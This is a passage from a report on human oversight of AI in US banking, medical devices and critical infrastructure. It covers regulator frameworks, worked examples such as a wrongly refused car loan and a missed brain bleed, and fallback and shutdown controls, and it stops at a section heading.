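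A credit union might buy one product to decide on car loans and use no other AI. Its technology looks Minimal because it has a single isolated application, but its business impact looks Embedded because the software uses members' financial data to make decisions about them. If the credit union is classified as Minimal, 104 of the 230 objectives no longer apply, yet the lack of other AI does nothing to help a member whom the software wrongly refuses. For all oversight matters, an institution like this should go by its highest answer.

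### The OCC's guide for examiners

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, federal savings associations and the federal branches of foreign banks. On 4 November 2026 it issued a supervisory framework for its examiners, who inspect those banks. The bulletin announcing it, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), uses the term federal agencies must now use for AI. The framework covers many uses of AI, including credit decisions, payments, fraud detection and customer service.

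The OCC's supervisory framework for bank examiners sets no expectations for banks, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). The framework creates no enforceable standards. It mostly uses "may" and "could" to describe what a bank does, which is weaker even than the "should" of ISO guidance.

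Banks will still read the framework closely because it indicates what examiners will ask. Tolomia (2026), in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus*, reported that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were already asking about AI governance, vendors and kill switches in routine examinations. The OCC also still expects every activity, novel or traditional, to be safe, sound and lawful. An examiner who finds that nobody can switch off a lending system can therefore object that the bank is running an unsafe operation, even though departing from the framework is not itself grounds for objection.

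The framework has sixteen components in six groups, which the OCC calls pillars. The component on human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop controls comes under two of them. Under "Control" it belongs with the measures that prevent an unsafe action, and under "Oversight" with the question of who monitors the system and who is accountable for it. As Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises them, the two terms generally mean:

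- **Human in the loop:** a person reviews and approves an output or action before anyone uses it or the system carries it out.
- **Human on the loop:** a person actively monitors the system, with the authority and the practical ability to intervene.

These definitions are better than most. The first includes approval as well as timing, so a refusal letter that goes out after 24 hours unless somebody cancels it would not count as "in the loop". This agrees with Baum and Laux but differs from AESIA's test. The second includes "practical ability", which rules out a supervisor who has the authority to stop the system but no login.

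Four factors help set the level of human involvement: the potential consequences, the system's autonomy, whether anyone can reverse the result, and the operating volume. Volume is hard to weigh because it can be a reason for either less or more involvement. A bank with 5,000 applications a day has a strong financial reason to keep people out of the loop, but a fault in its system will also hurt more applicants before anyone notices.

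(The OCC used AI to help prepare the framework, and a person reviewed, edited and approved the content. By its own definition, that was a human in the loop.)

### Risk tiers, and a circle to avoid

The framework ends with an illustrative method for sorting uses of AI into risk tiers and illustrative definitions of those tiers. The OCC set no requirements, so no tier has a mandatory human role. The framework links tiers to oversight through a general principle that controls could be stronger when the consequences of failure or misuse are greater. Uses with greater consequences "may warrant" tighter limits on autonomy, more direct human oversight, more independent validation and stronger arrangements for recovery.

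A system's risk depends less on its technical sophistication than one might expect. The OCC gives the example of a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions, which could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. This seems right, and it is useful to a bank whose specialists would rather spend their time on the more sophisticated model.

The OCC suggests three bases for classifying a use: the potential consequences, the transfer of agency (how far the system acts in a person's place) and the degree of human oversight. The third can lead a bank to rely on oversight without testing whether it works. Suppose a lending system produces 100 wrong refusals a week and an underwriter has to sign each one. Because a person is in the loop, the bank puts the system in a lower tier, so it tests the system less and no longer checks whether the underwriter catches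 any errors. The tier would be the same whether the underwriter caught 70 of the wrong refusals, leaving 30 people a week without a loan they should have had, or caught ten, leaving 90.

A bank can avoid this by first classifying the system as though nobody reviewed its outputs, then lowering the tier only as far as its measurements of the reviewers justify.

Other components relate to the three NIST subcategories from the crosswalk. For roles (GOVERN 3.2), Morrison Foerster lists accountable executives, an owner for each use, and approval at meaningful points in the system's life. For oversight processes (MAP 3.5), a bank may document, before deployment and again after a material change, which circumstances call for human review or suspension. These circumstances correspond to the trigger in the insurer's control. MAP 3.5 does not include such a trigger.

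The largest addition is to MANAGE 2.4, which calls for a mechanism to switch a system off and a person responsible for it. For more consequential or autonomous uses, a bank may also document and test how it would detect a failure, contain it, suspend the system, continue operating without it and remedy any harm to customers. A bank learns much more from switching the system off during a quiet period and having staff process applications by hand than from only writing a procedure.

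State agencies, rather than the OCC, supervise about 79% of US banks (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). In September 2026, their umbrella group published its own set of questions, documents and risk tiers for examining AI. A bank that switches from a national to a state charter could therefore face different questions about the same lending system.

### What replaced SR 11-7

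US banks had guidance on checking their models long before NIST wrote about AI. The Federal Reserve issued SR 11-7 in 2011, and the OCC adopted the same text as Bulletin 2011-12. Its central idea was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective and informed people who can get a model changed. These people needed competence, the right incentives and enough influence. The same description fits a good human overseer. A claims handler whose manager counts files closed per hour, for example, lacks the right incentives.

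On 17 April 2026 the OCC (2026), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued updated guidance and rescinded the previous version. The OCC described the change as part of an effort to reduce unnecessary burden and focus examinations on risk. The OCC published the new guidance as Bulletin 2026-13, and the Federal Reserve published it as SR 26-2. The compliance guide *OCC Bulletin 2026-13* (2026) describes the guidance as principles-based, unenforceable and aimed mainly at banks with at least $30 billion in assets.

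The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI. The OCC confirms this in the first footnote of its examiner framework, where it says that the principles of Bulletin 2026-13 apply to "non-generative and non-agentic" models, so the framework is more applicable to generative and agentic ones. The guidance covers an older type of credit score, but not a language model that reads an applicant's documents or an agent that collects missing papers and sends the decision.

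A bank's own risk management and governance practices should still guide the controls for anything SR 26-2 leaves out, according to a footnote quoted in Cutover's *What SR 26-2 means for banks deploying agentic AI*. The OCC (2026) also announced in its April bulletin that the agencies planned a request for information on model risk, particularly banks' use of AI, which would ask the public questions but impose no duties.

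The boundary is hard to apply in a lending department, where one decision may pass through both kinds of model. The bank's validation team can test the credit score thoroughly under Bulletin 2026-13 while one of the score's inputs comes from a language model that nobody has tested to the same standard. Any bank that combines the two should validate the whole chain, because the applicant receives a single decision that depends on both.

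### A refused loan

In this hypothetical example, a nurse applies to a national bank for an $18,000 car loan. A language model calculates monthly income from the nurse's bank statements. A statistical model then scores the risk of default, and a fixed rule rejects any applicant whose debt payments, including those on the new loan, would exceed 40% of income.

The nurse's debt payments would be $1,300 a month. The nurse earns $2,900 a month at one hospital and $1,200 at another, but the language model misclassifies the second hospital's deposits as transfers between the nurse's own accounts. It therefore reports an income of $2,900 instead of $4,100. This makes the debt ratio 45% instead of 32%, and the system proposes a refusal.

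MAP 3.5 leaves the content of the oversight process to the bank. This bank requires an underwriter to sign any refusal for which software has read the income from documents. This trigger fits the weakness in how the software reads income. A trigger based on low credit scores would have missed the nurse's case, because the nurse's score is fine.

Under GOVERN 3.2, the bank also distinguishes the underwriter's role from that of staff who only operate the system. The underwriter can reverse any refusal up to $25,000 without asking a manager.

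Whether the underwriter catches the mistake depends largely on what the screen shows. If it shows only "debt ratio 45%, limit 40%", a conscientious underwriter would sign, because the numbers are consistent with each other and the rule is clear. The mistake was made one step earlier, and to find it the underwriter needs to see the income figure, the payments the language model counted and the ones it left out. Two regular payments from a hospital would then be hard to miss.

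The underwriter finds them and approves the loan. The bank's record of the override looks like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Proposed decision | Refuse: debt payments are 45% of income |
| Final decision | Approve: debt payments are 32% of income |
| Reason for the change | Income misread; second employer's pay counted as transfers |
| Reviewer | Underwriter with authority up to $25,000 |
| Time | Signed on day 4; file open for seven minutes |
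| Passed on to | The team that maintains the document reader |

Banks are more likely to leave out the last row than any other. Without it, the underwriter has helped one nurse, but the language model goes on misreading everybody else with two jobs. If the team includes it and counts thirty overrides in a week with the same reason, the person responsible under MANAGE 2.4 can switch off the document reader and have staff enter incomes by hand, while the credit score stays in use. The bank should then check earlier refusals for the same fault, since some of those applicants will have had a less attentive underwriter.

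### The letter to the applicant

Now suppose that the underwriter is in a hurry and signs the refusal. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, govern what the nurse receives. The bank must notify the nurse of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. It must also give the specific principal reasons for a refusal, or tell the nurse of the right to ask for them. A statement that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. (If the bank relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act adds further disclosures, and some states have their own rules on automated decisions.)

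According to Morrison Foerster's summary of the OCC's position, using AI doesn't change a bank's legal obligations, although AI's complexity and opacity may make an outcome harder to explain. If a bank can't find out why its system refused a loan, it therefore has a legal problem as well as a technical one.

The nurse's letter gives the reason as "excessive obligations in relation to income", a phrase from the sample form in Regulation B. The phrase accurately describes what the software did but is almost no help to the nurse. Regulation B does not require the bank to explain how a factor counted against an applicant, so the bank can leave the $2,900 out of the letter. The nurse may conclude that the bank is strict about debt and borrow elsewhere at a higher rate.

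One more sentence would change that: "We calculated your monthly income as $2,900." The nurse knows the right figure better than an underwriter does and could correct it in a phone call. Disclosing the figure is probably the cheapest control the bank could adopt for errors of this kind, and it would make the appeals process under MEASURE 3.3 far more useful. Banks are often wary of letting applicants work out how a model operates, but an applicant's own income reveals very little about that.

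The reasons must also be the ones the bank actually relied on. In a third version of the example, the underwriter corrects the income but still refuses the loan because the nurse missed three credit-card payments last year. If software drafts the letter from the system's original output, the letter will cite excessive obligations, which is no longer the reason. The letter must take its reason from the underwriter's record, so the record has to include that reason and not just "agreed" or "changed". The simplest arrangement is to have underwriters choose from the same list of reasons that the letters use, with space for a note.

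The 30-day deadline also limits how long a refusal can wait for a signature. A bank that is short of underwriters will be tempted to release unread refusals on day 29. It would do better to set an internal limit of, say, 20 days, after which other trained staff take over the oldest files.

Regulation B also requires a bank to keep a consumer's application, and the information used to evaluate it, for 25 months after notifying the consumer of its decision. That information arguably includes the underwriter's notes, so a bank that deleted them after 90 days would risk violating the rule to save a little money on storage.

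## Medical devices and clinical care

A hospital that buys AI software shares the design of human oversight with the software's maker, whereas a bank designs most of its own review of refused loans. The maker decides what the screen shows and what the manual warns about. The hospital decides who uses the software, how much time they have and what happens when it fails. A clinician then makes a judgement about the patient. Each of the three can do its part properly and still assume that another has dealt with the rest.

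| Party | What it controls | Closest general provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Device maker | Design, risk analysis, tests with users, labelling | MAP 2.2, A.8.2 |
| Hospital | Choice of tool, local testing, staffing, order of work, shutdown | GOVERN 3.2, MAP 3.5, MANAGE 2.4 |
| Clinician | Judgement about the patient, overrides, reports of faults | MANAGE 4.1, A.3.3 |

The provisions in the last row apply to the hospital rather than the clinician, whose personal duties come from licensing rules and malpractice law.

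### When decision support counts as a device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees software that meets the legal definition of a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some decision-support software out of that definition, so a hospital may be the first outside body to check it. According to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance from January, software is excluded only if it meets four criteria:

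1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a diagnostic test or sensor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's diagnoses or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not a patient.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, and so not to rely primarily on it.

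The fourth criterion comes closer to defining real oversight than anything in the NIST AI RMF. FDA recommends that developers meet it by identifying the intended users, the patients and the input data, and by describing in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm. FDA also recommends that the output give relevant facts about the individual patient and point out missing or unexpected data.

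One of FDA's examples is a tool that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, and its users have enough time to think. It still fails the fourth criterion because doctors can disagree with its suggestions but can't check them. They can't tell which information it took from the patient's record, whether the test data were independent of the training data, or which variables influenced the result.

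FDA also does not consider the criterion met for critical, time-sensitive decisions, because the professional is unlikely to have time for an independent review. It does not intend to enforce device rules for a tool that estimates the risk of future cardiovascular events from factors such as weight, smoking and blood pressure, but it would regulate the same tool if it predicted events in the next 24 hours. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency still hasn't explained when a decision becomes "time critical".

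The test is weak because it concerns what the software makes possible, not what clinicians do with it. FDA says developers may need usability testing only "in some cases". A doctor with four minutes per patient won't read the full report of a clinical study, but software that supplies the report can pass. This resembles the circular reasoning in the bank's risk tiers, where having a reviewer justified lighter checks but nobody measured the reviewer's performance. A hospital should therefore do more of its own testing on software that FDA does not regulate.

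Under the first criterion, a tool that finds abnormalities in a medical image is a device, however well it explains its results. FDA does not intend to regulate a tool that drafts a summary from a radiologist's written findings.

### Labelling, updates and generative AI

FDA's main guidance on AI-enabled devices has been a draft since January 2025. Finalising it is among the agency's top priorities for fiscal year 2027, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

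According to King & Spalding's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on Submission Recommendations for AI-Enabled Device Software Functions*, the draft recommends labelling that states that the device uses AI and describes, among other things, its inputs and outputs, degree of automation, performance and all known limitations. The labelling should be "at a reading level that is appropriate for the intended user". FDA also recommends a model card, a short, structured summary of the device.

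These documents would give a hospital much of what it needs for MAP 2.2 and A.8.2. But they may stay in the purchasing department, so someone has to make sure the people who use the device see them.

Devices also change after purchase. In August 2025, FDA issued guidance on predetermined change control plans. In these plans, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens, a maker describes the modifications it will make to an AI-enabled device and how it will assess them. The plans help makers improve their products, but a hospital that tested version 3 knows much less about version 4. The hospital's contract should require notice of each update, with enough time to repeat the test.

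In August, FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on generative AI, seeking comments on risk assessment, evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards. In it, FDA considers how independently a device acts and how consequential an incorrect output would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The Chamber, which represents device makers among others, supports this structure but wants FDA to refine it. Independence will be hard to judge. A maker could describe a system that drafts clinical orders as less independent because a doctor signs each one, whether or not the doctor reads it.

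### Risk analysis and tests with users

ISO 14971:2019, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, requires the maker to identify hazards, estimate how likely and how severe the resulting harm would be, reduce the risks and keep collecting information after the device is on sale. The maker also has to define the acceptable level of risk, as users of the NIST AI RMF do, because the standard does not set one.

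Suppose a company makes software that looks for bleeding in CT scans of the head and moves suspected cases to the top of the radiologist's worklist. One hazard is that it misses a bleed, and the patient waits behind people who are less ill. The company could estimate the probability of harm per scan as follows:

Probability of harm = share of scans with a bleed × share of bleeds missed × share of missed patients harmed by the wait

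If each share is 10% (an invented figure), the result is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or one harmed patient in 1,000 scans. The company can reduce the second share by improving the algorithm. The third depends largely on how long the hospital keeps patients waiting, which the company can only guess.

ISO 14971 also ranks the ways to reduce a risk, with safe design first, then protective measures, then safety information and training. The radiologist's eventual reading of every scan is not a protective measure against delay, because the radiologist can find the bleed only after opening the scan, when the patient has already waited.

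IEC 62366-1 (2015, amended 2020) covers usability engineering. Under the standard, the maker describes the intended users and their surroundings, identifies the tasks in which a mistake could cause harm, tests early designs with users, and then tests the final interface to show that people can use it safely. These tests can reveal problems that don't show up in the algorithm's accuracy figures. If radiologists take the absence of a flag to mean "no bleed", the maker has a use error to address, even though the software worked as designed.

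FDA's draft guidance on AI-enabled devices addresses similar topics. *FDA's human factors expectations AI-enabled software functions* (Henry and Forton, 2026) describes the guidance's recommendations on use risks, interface design and validation testing, and discusses usability in terms of a "Human-AI Team".

Such tests are usually small. FDA's 2016 guidance on human factors suggests at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. With that many, a mistake that one user in ten makes has a 79% chance of appearing at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁵), but a mistake that one user in 100 makes has only a 14% chance. The tests are therefore much more likely to find a confusing label than a rare lapse. They also can't show how a radiologist will behave after six months of mostly correct flags. Trials of automation bias among physicians are better suited to answer that question.

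### The hospital's part

The Joint Commission accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) is a membership body of health systems, technology companies, patient groups and others. In September 2025 they published joint guidance for organisations that use AI tools rather than develop them. Joint Commission and CHAI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* has seven elements, five of which bear directly on oversight:

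- **Governance:** The hospital designates someone with suitable technical expertise to lead its use of AI and regularly updates its board.
- **Monitoring:** It checks tools more often when they inform or drive clinical decisions, and agrees with suppliers who does the monitoring.
- **Reporting:** It records AI-related harm and near misses as patient safety events, and shares them confidentially with an independent organisation.
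- **Disclosure:** It notifies patients "when appropriate" that AI directly affects their care, and obtains consent where relevant.
- **Training:** It trains users for their role and for the particular tool.

The other two elements cover data security, and risk and bias. The guidance also recommends local validation, which means testing a tool on the hospital's own patients. Suppose the maker of the bleed detector reports a 10% miss rate. The hospital runs the tool on 200 old scans, 20 of which show a bleed, and it misses five. If the true miss rate were 10%, the tool would miss five or more only about 4% of the time, so the hospital has good reason to suspect that the tool performs worse on its patients or scanners. A 25% miss rate would raise the estimated harm from one patient per 1,000 scans to one per 400. Twenty bleeds are too few to measure the miss rate precisely, but the result justifies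 calling the maker and running a larger test.

The disclosure element is weak because the hospital decides when it is appropriate to notify patients. A patient whose scan the software moved down the list might never find out, though they would probably want to know.

The larger omission is human oversight of individual outputs. The guidance warns about overreliance on AI, but none of its seven elements covers who reviews an output, who may override it or who may switch a tool off. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 122 studies on accountability for language models and found a similar gap. The studies refer to human oversight without specifying who reviews, on what evidence and with what authority to overrule.

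Baker Donelson's *AI Governance in Health Care* describes the Joint Commission and CHAI guidance as building directly on NIST's principles, which seems to overstate the connection. The guidance lists the NIST AI RMF as one of several frameworks the Joint Commission reviewed, and it cites none of the RMF's subcategories. A hospital that needs a crosswalk between the two would have to make its own.

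On 27 May 2026, CHAI (2026) released playbooks with baseline controls in eight areas, including risk and impact assessment, third-party management, and training. The Joint Commission (2026) launched a voluntary certification on 1 June. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* reports that the certification covers governance, data management, risk and bias, monitoring and validation, and transparency and training. Hackensack Meridian Health was the first organisation to earn it, according to Hughes (2026).

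The certification does not validate individual products, so a hospital could be certified and still use a tool that misses a quarter of bleeds, although the hospital's monitoring ought to reveal this eventually. The American College of Radiology plans a more specialised scheme that will evaluate radiology facilities' governance, deployment and monitoring of AI, starting with ten pilot sites in 2027, according to Jeffries (2026), in *ACR launches world’s 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*.

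### A bleed at the bottom of the list

On a Saturday evening, a network fault delays a hospital's scans, and 40 head scans reach the worklist together at 8 p.m. The one radiologist on duty needs six minutes to read each scan. Four of the patients have a bleed. The software flags three of them, misses the fourth, and also flags five patients who don't have a bleed.

The table shows the average time before the radiologist opens a scan. In the last two rows, the software also marks 20 scans as low priority, including the missed bleed, and sends them to the bottom of the list.

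| Reading order | Each flagged bleed | The missed bleed |
|---|---|---|
| Order in which staff took the scans | 117 minutes | 117 minutes |
| Flagged scans first | 21 minutes | 141 minutes |
| Flagged scans first, low priority last | 21 minutes | 177 minutes |
| The same, with a second radiologist after 90 minutes | 21 minutes | 132 minutes |

Even in the third row, the software cuts the average wait for the four patients with a brain bleed from 117 minutes to 60. But the fourth patient waits an hour longer than they would without it, which can matter a great deal with a brain bleed. The low-priority flag accounts for 36 minutes of that delay.

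A radiologist must sign every diagnosis before it leaves the department, so the hospital can truthfully describe the arrangement as "human in the loop". However, nobody has to approve the reading order. The software's order takes effect unless somebody changes it, so the radiologist is at most a human on the loop for that decision.

The radiologist is also badly placed to override the low-priority flag, because they would have to suspect a bleed in a scan they haven't opened. The emergency doctor, who saw the patient collapse, has a much better reason to move the scan up and should have the authority to do so.

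FDA's classification rule for this type of software describes a tool that notifies clinicians of time-sensitive scans, does not remove cases from the reading queue, and leaves the standard of care as the default for every case. A tool that sends scans to the bottom of the list fits that description poorly, although the scans stay in the queue. A hospital can cause the same delay if it sorts its worklist by the software's score.

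The four general provisions could lead to these controls:

| Provision | Subject | The hospital's control |
|---|---|---|
| MAP 2.2 | Labelling | A one-page summary gives the maker's miss rate, the hospital's own result and the scans the tool can't handle, such as those of children. These scans keep their ordinary place. |
| MAP 3.5 | Reading order | An emergency doctor's urgent request outranks the software. If any scan has waited 90 minutes, the department calls a second radiologist. |
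| MANAGE 2.4 | Fallback worklist | The radiologist on duty can switch off the sorting, which returns the list to clinical urgency and then arrival time. |
| A.8.2 | Incident reports | The user instructions explain which delays and misses to report, to whom, and with what details. |

The last match is approximate. A.8.2 covers the reporting instructions and much of the labelling, but reports from staff fit better under A.3.3, and reports from patients under A.8.3.

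The fallback has two requirements that are easy to overlook. The hospital must keep the scans' original arrival times so that it can return the worklist to that order. It also needs an alarm for when the software stops processing scans, because staff could otherwise mistake the lack of flags for a lack of urgent cases.

Incident reports are harder to get right, because this case leaves no obvious error in the files. The radiologist opens the scan at 10.57 p.m., finds the bleed and writes an accurate report. Nobody has overridden anything, and the case would pass an audit of diagnoses. To expose the delay, the incident form needs to record when the scan arrived, what priority the software gave it, when the radiologist opened it and the software version.

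If the device may have contributed to a death, federal rules require the hospital to report the death to FDA and the maker within ten working days. The hospital must report a serious injury to the maker. It could report other errors and near misses to ECRI, a patient safety organisation that opened its reporting network to AI errors in August (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*).

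### Who may refuse to pay for care

Triage software can delay care without formally deciding anything. California's law on health insurers' coverage decisions explicitly covers delay. SB 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits software that insurers use to review medical necessity from denying, delaying or modifying care on that ground. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the specific clinical issues, may determine medical necessity. That person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

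This California rule is much fuller than MAP 3.5 because it specifies who decides, what competence they need and what information they must use. Other California rules set deadlines for the decision, generally five business days, or 72 hours when the patient faces a serious and imminent threat. They also require a denial sent to the treating provider to include the name and telephone number of the professional responsible. This requirement is easy to implement and probably effective, because a physician who may have to defend a refusal to a colleague has a reason to read the file.

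The law sets no minimum time per file. A physician who decides 240 requests in an eight-hour day has two minutes for each, which is hardly enough to consider a long medical history. The scope of the ban on delay is also unclear. If software puts a request at the bottom of the physician's queue because the treatment looks unnecessary, the insurer has arguably let the software delay care on grounds of medical necessity. An insurer can avoid this problem by sorting requests by clinical urgency and deadline.

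State insurance law generally doesn't apply to Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare. Federal rules require these plans to determine medical necessity from the patient's individual circumstances, including medical history, physicians' recommendations and clinical notes. Before a plan denies coverage for lack of medical necessity, a physician or other professional with appropriate expertise must review the decision. In February 2024 guidance, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services explained that plans may use algorithms to assist with these decisions, but can't base them on a larger data set instead of the patient's own circumstances.

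The agency's example was software that predicts how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. Suppose it predicts 17 days in a nursing facility for a patient with a broken hip, and on day 17 the patient still can't get from the bed to a chair. The plan can't stop paying just because the predicted date has arrived. It must first reassess the patient and find that they no longer qualify for that level of care.

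The prediction can still influence the reassessment. A reviewer who sees "expected discharge: today" in the file may look for signs of recovery. The plan could reduce that risk by showing the therapist's notes first and the predicted date only after the reviewer has recorded a decision.

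## Energy, water and other critical infrastructure

Some physical processes fail faster than a person can respond, so even a well-trained human reviewer cannot safeguard them. At a water company, for example, a pump working against a closed valve can burst a pipe before an operator has found the right screen. A bank, by contrast, can hold a refused loan for a day while an underwriter reads the file.

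*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) contrasts a bank's AI failure, which might cause an unneeded fraud alert, with a failed control system at a utility, which might leave people without power or water. The comparison somewhat understates the harm at banks, whose software also refuses loans, but it is right about utilities. The paper also predicts that AI will gradually displace workers, which would leave fewer opportunities for people to intervene in real time.

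### Time to harm

Once a fault has begun, a person can prevent the harm only if:

Time to harm > detection time + decision time + action time

Suppose a water company uses AI to run its pumps and valves as cheaply as possible. The table uses invented figures to compare two faults. In the second, a tank with 450 cubic metres of free space gains 15 cubic metres of water a minute, so it overflows after 30 minutes.

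| Fault | Time to harm | Detect | Decide | Act | Total response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software closes a valve while a pump is running | 12 seconds | 15 seconds | 20 seconds | 10 seconds | 45 seconds |
| Software overfills a storage tank | 30 minutes | 5 minutes | 4 minutes | 6 minutes | 15 minutes |

Better training would not protect the pipe, because detection alone takes 15 seconds and even an operator who then responded instantly would be three seconds late. With the tank, the operator has 15 minutes to spare, so a person is a reasonable safeguard there.

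Both cases have a human on the loop, since the software acts unless somebody stops it. If the valve could not close without an operator's approval, a slow response would delay the closure but not damage the pipe. Requiring approval is safe only when the action can wait. After a large power station fails, the grid needs replacement power within seconds, and a control system that waited for approval could cause a blackout. The company therefore has to work out, for each action, how soon harm would follow if the software acted wrongly and how soon it would follow if the software failed to act.

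### NIST's concept note

NIST has started work on an AI RMF profile for critical infrastructure, which includes energy, water and transportation according to ANSI's *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026). So far it has published a short concept note, dated 7 April 2026. The profile is meant to guide operators towards particular risk management practices and help them communicate their requirements to developers and suppliers. The help with communicating requirements may be more useful, because few water companies write their own control software.

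*Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) lists eight examples of AI systems that infrastructure operators might use. They include agents that respond to cyberattacks within tested limits, plant monitors that watch for conditions outside the range engineers have verified, and robots with redundant safety systems. Only two of the eight examples mention people. An optimisation system alerts "human supervisors to take additional measures" when conditions become unfavourable, and a system that monitors compliance and risk keeps a human in the loop.

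The only explicit human in the loop therefore oversees compliance work, where there is usually time to read. For robots and vehicles, Sheh and Stanley rely instead on "deterministic fail-safe controllers". They don't explain the difference, but it is consistent with people having less time to intervene in those systems.

They also list stringent requirements that the profile will address, among them explainability and three properties from engineering:

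- **Deterministic behaviour:** the same inputs and starting conditions always produce the same output.
- **Graceful degradation:** performance declines in manageable steps. If the water company's demand forecast fails, the pumps could follow a fixed timetable.
- **Fail-safe operation:** a failure leaves the process in a safe state, for instance with the pump stopped.

Deterministic software can still close the wrong valve every time the same conditions arise, but engineers can reproduce the fault and test the repair. Fail-safe operation is hard because shutting equipment down can also cause harm. Stopping a pump protects the pipe, but the town runs out of water if the pump stays off for long enough.

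NIST does not seem to have published a draft profile as of early December 2026. A topic page it updated on 30 September still listed only the concept note. NIST is gathering suggestions from a community of interest, including on which existing policies need reinterpreting for infrastructure.

### The joint guidance on operational technology

Operators already have fuller advice in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the voluntary guidance on 3 December 2025 with the National Security Agency, the FBI and agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Its four principles are to understand AI, consider whether it suits the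 job, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafes.

CISA separates passive AI, which makes recommendations, from active AI, which directly influences control. One of its passive examples is a system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. A maintenance engineer has ample time to question such a prediction, and CISA suggests feeding the recommendations into the operator's existing process for approving changes.

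CISA urges caution with active systems because "problems can escalate before operators become aware of them". For the water company, detecting a problem may take longer than the problem takes to cause harm. Where AI updates the control logic, CISA recommends using safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes in the system's state to set the points at which a person intervenes. It also advises operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, citing safety and latency.

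That advice is sound for actions that can wait. Where a human in the loop would be too slow, it amounts to keeping AI out of direct control, which may well be what the agencies intend.

CISA advises that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. Such models can fabricate plausible answers, and their developers usually build in some randomness. CISA uses the Purdue model, which arranges industrial systems in levels from sensors and motors (level 0) to business networks (levels 4 and 5), to describe where each type of AI is usually used. Predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, perhaps on data exported from the plant. Language models have improved considerably in the year since CISA gave this advice, but controlling equipment such as valves still requires predictable, timely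 output.

The most useful advice for MANAGE 2.4, on taking a system out of use, concerns the fallback:

- Every AI-enabled process should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control.
- Operators should set thresholds in advance for falling back, such as a drop in the quality of the AI's outputs.
- Existing safety and incident procedures should cover the new ways in which the AI can fail, and how to bypass or replace it.
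- Contracts with suppliers should specify when AI features can be disabled, and leave that control with the operator.

CISA also recommends logging the AI's actions under an identity distinct from those of users and other machines. Without a separate identity, an investigator may be unable to tell whether a person or the software changed a pump's speed. CISA further recommends pushing data out of the control network to the AI, so that the AI has no standing access to that network. For a passive system, this is better than a policy, because software with no connection to the valves cannot start operating them after an update.

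### The draft Cyber AI Profile

NIST is developing a second profile relevant to infrastructure, based on its Cybersecurity Framework rather than the AI RMF. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (NIST IR 8596; Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) goes through the framework's 106 subcategories and adds AI-specific considerations where there are any. It ranks each subcategory from 1 (high priority) to 3 (foundational), separately for securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. Its examples of systems to secure include a power grid that uses AI to balance loads.

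Subcategory GV.OC-04 covers the services that others expect from an organisation, and GV.OC-05 covers the services on which it depends. For both, the draft calls for guardrails and backup plans. Users should also know how the AI makes decisions, when it makes mistakes and what to do about them. Both have the highest priority for securing AI systems. For AI used in defence, Megas and colleagues add human-in-the-loop checks and confidence thresholds, which indicate whether an output is reliable enough to act on.

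A utility should be careful with those confidence thresholds. A defence tool might notice odd traffic from a pump controller and disconnect it from the network. Acting quickly helps if the controller has been hacked, but after a false alarm the operators can no longer monitor a running pump. A threshold filters out low-confidence mistakes, but an attacker who manipulates the tool's inputs will try to cause a high-confidence one. The utility could also consider the consequences of disconnecting each device. It could let the tool isolate an office laptop automatically but require approval for a controller, unless that controller can run its pump safely without the network.

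The draft covers only cybersecurity, so it does not address a forecasting model that fails because of unusual weather. It also does not yet link its entries to the AI RMF. Megas and colleagues plan to add those links in a future version, after NIST revises the AI RMF. Until then, a utility has to connect the backup plans in GV.OC-04 with MANAGE 2.4 itself.

All this may change. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) reports more than 1,400 comments on the draft, and NIST is strengthening the parts on AI agents and on zero trust, an approach in which no user or device is trusted by default. NIST is also revising its main security guide for industrial systems, the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026). The September draft adds water and wastewater systems and follows the structure of the Cybersecurity Framework, which should make the guide easier to use alongside the Cyber AI Profile.

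### A shutdown system instead of a reviewer

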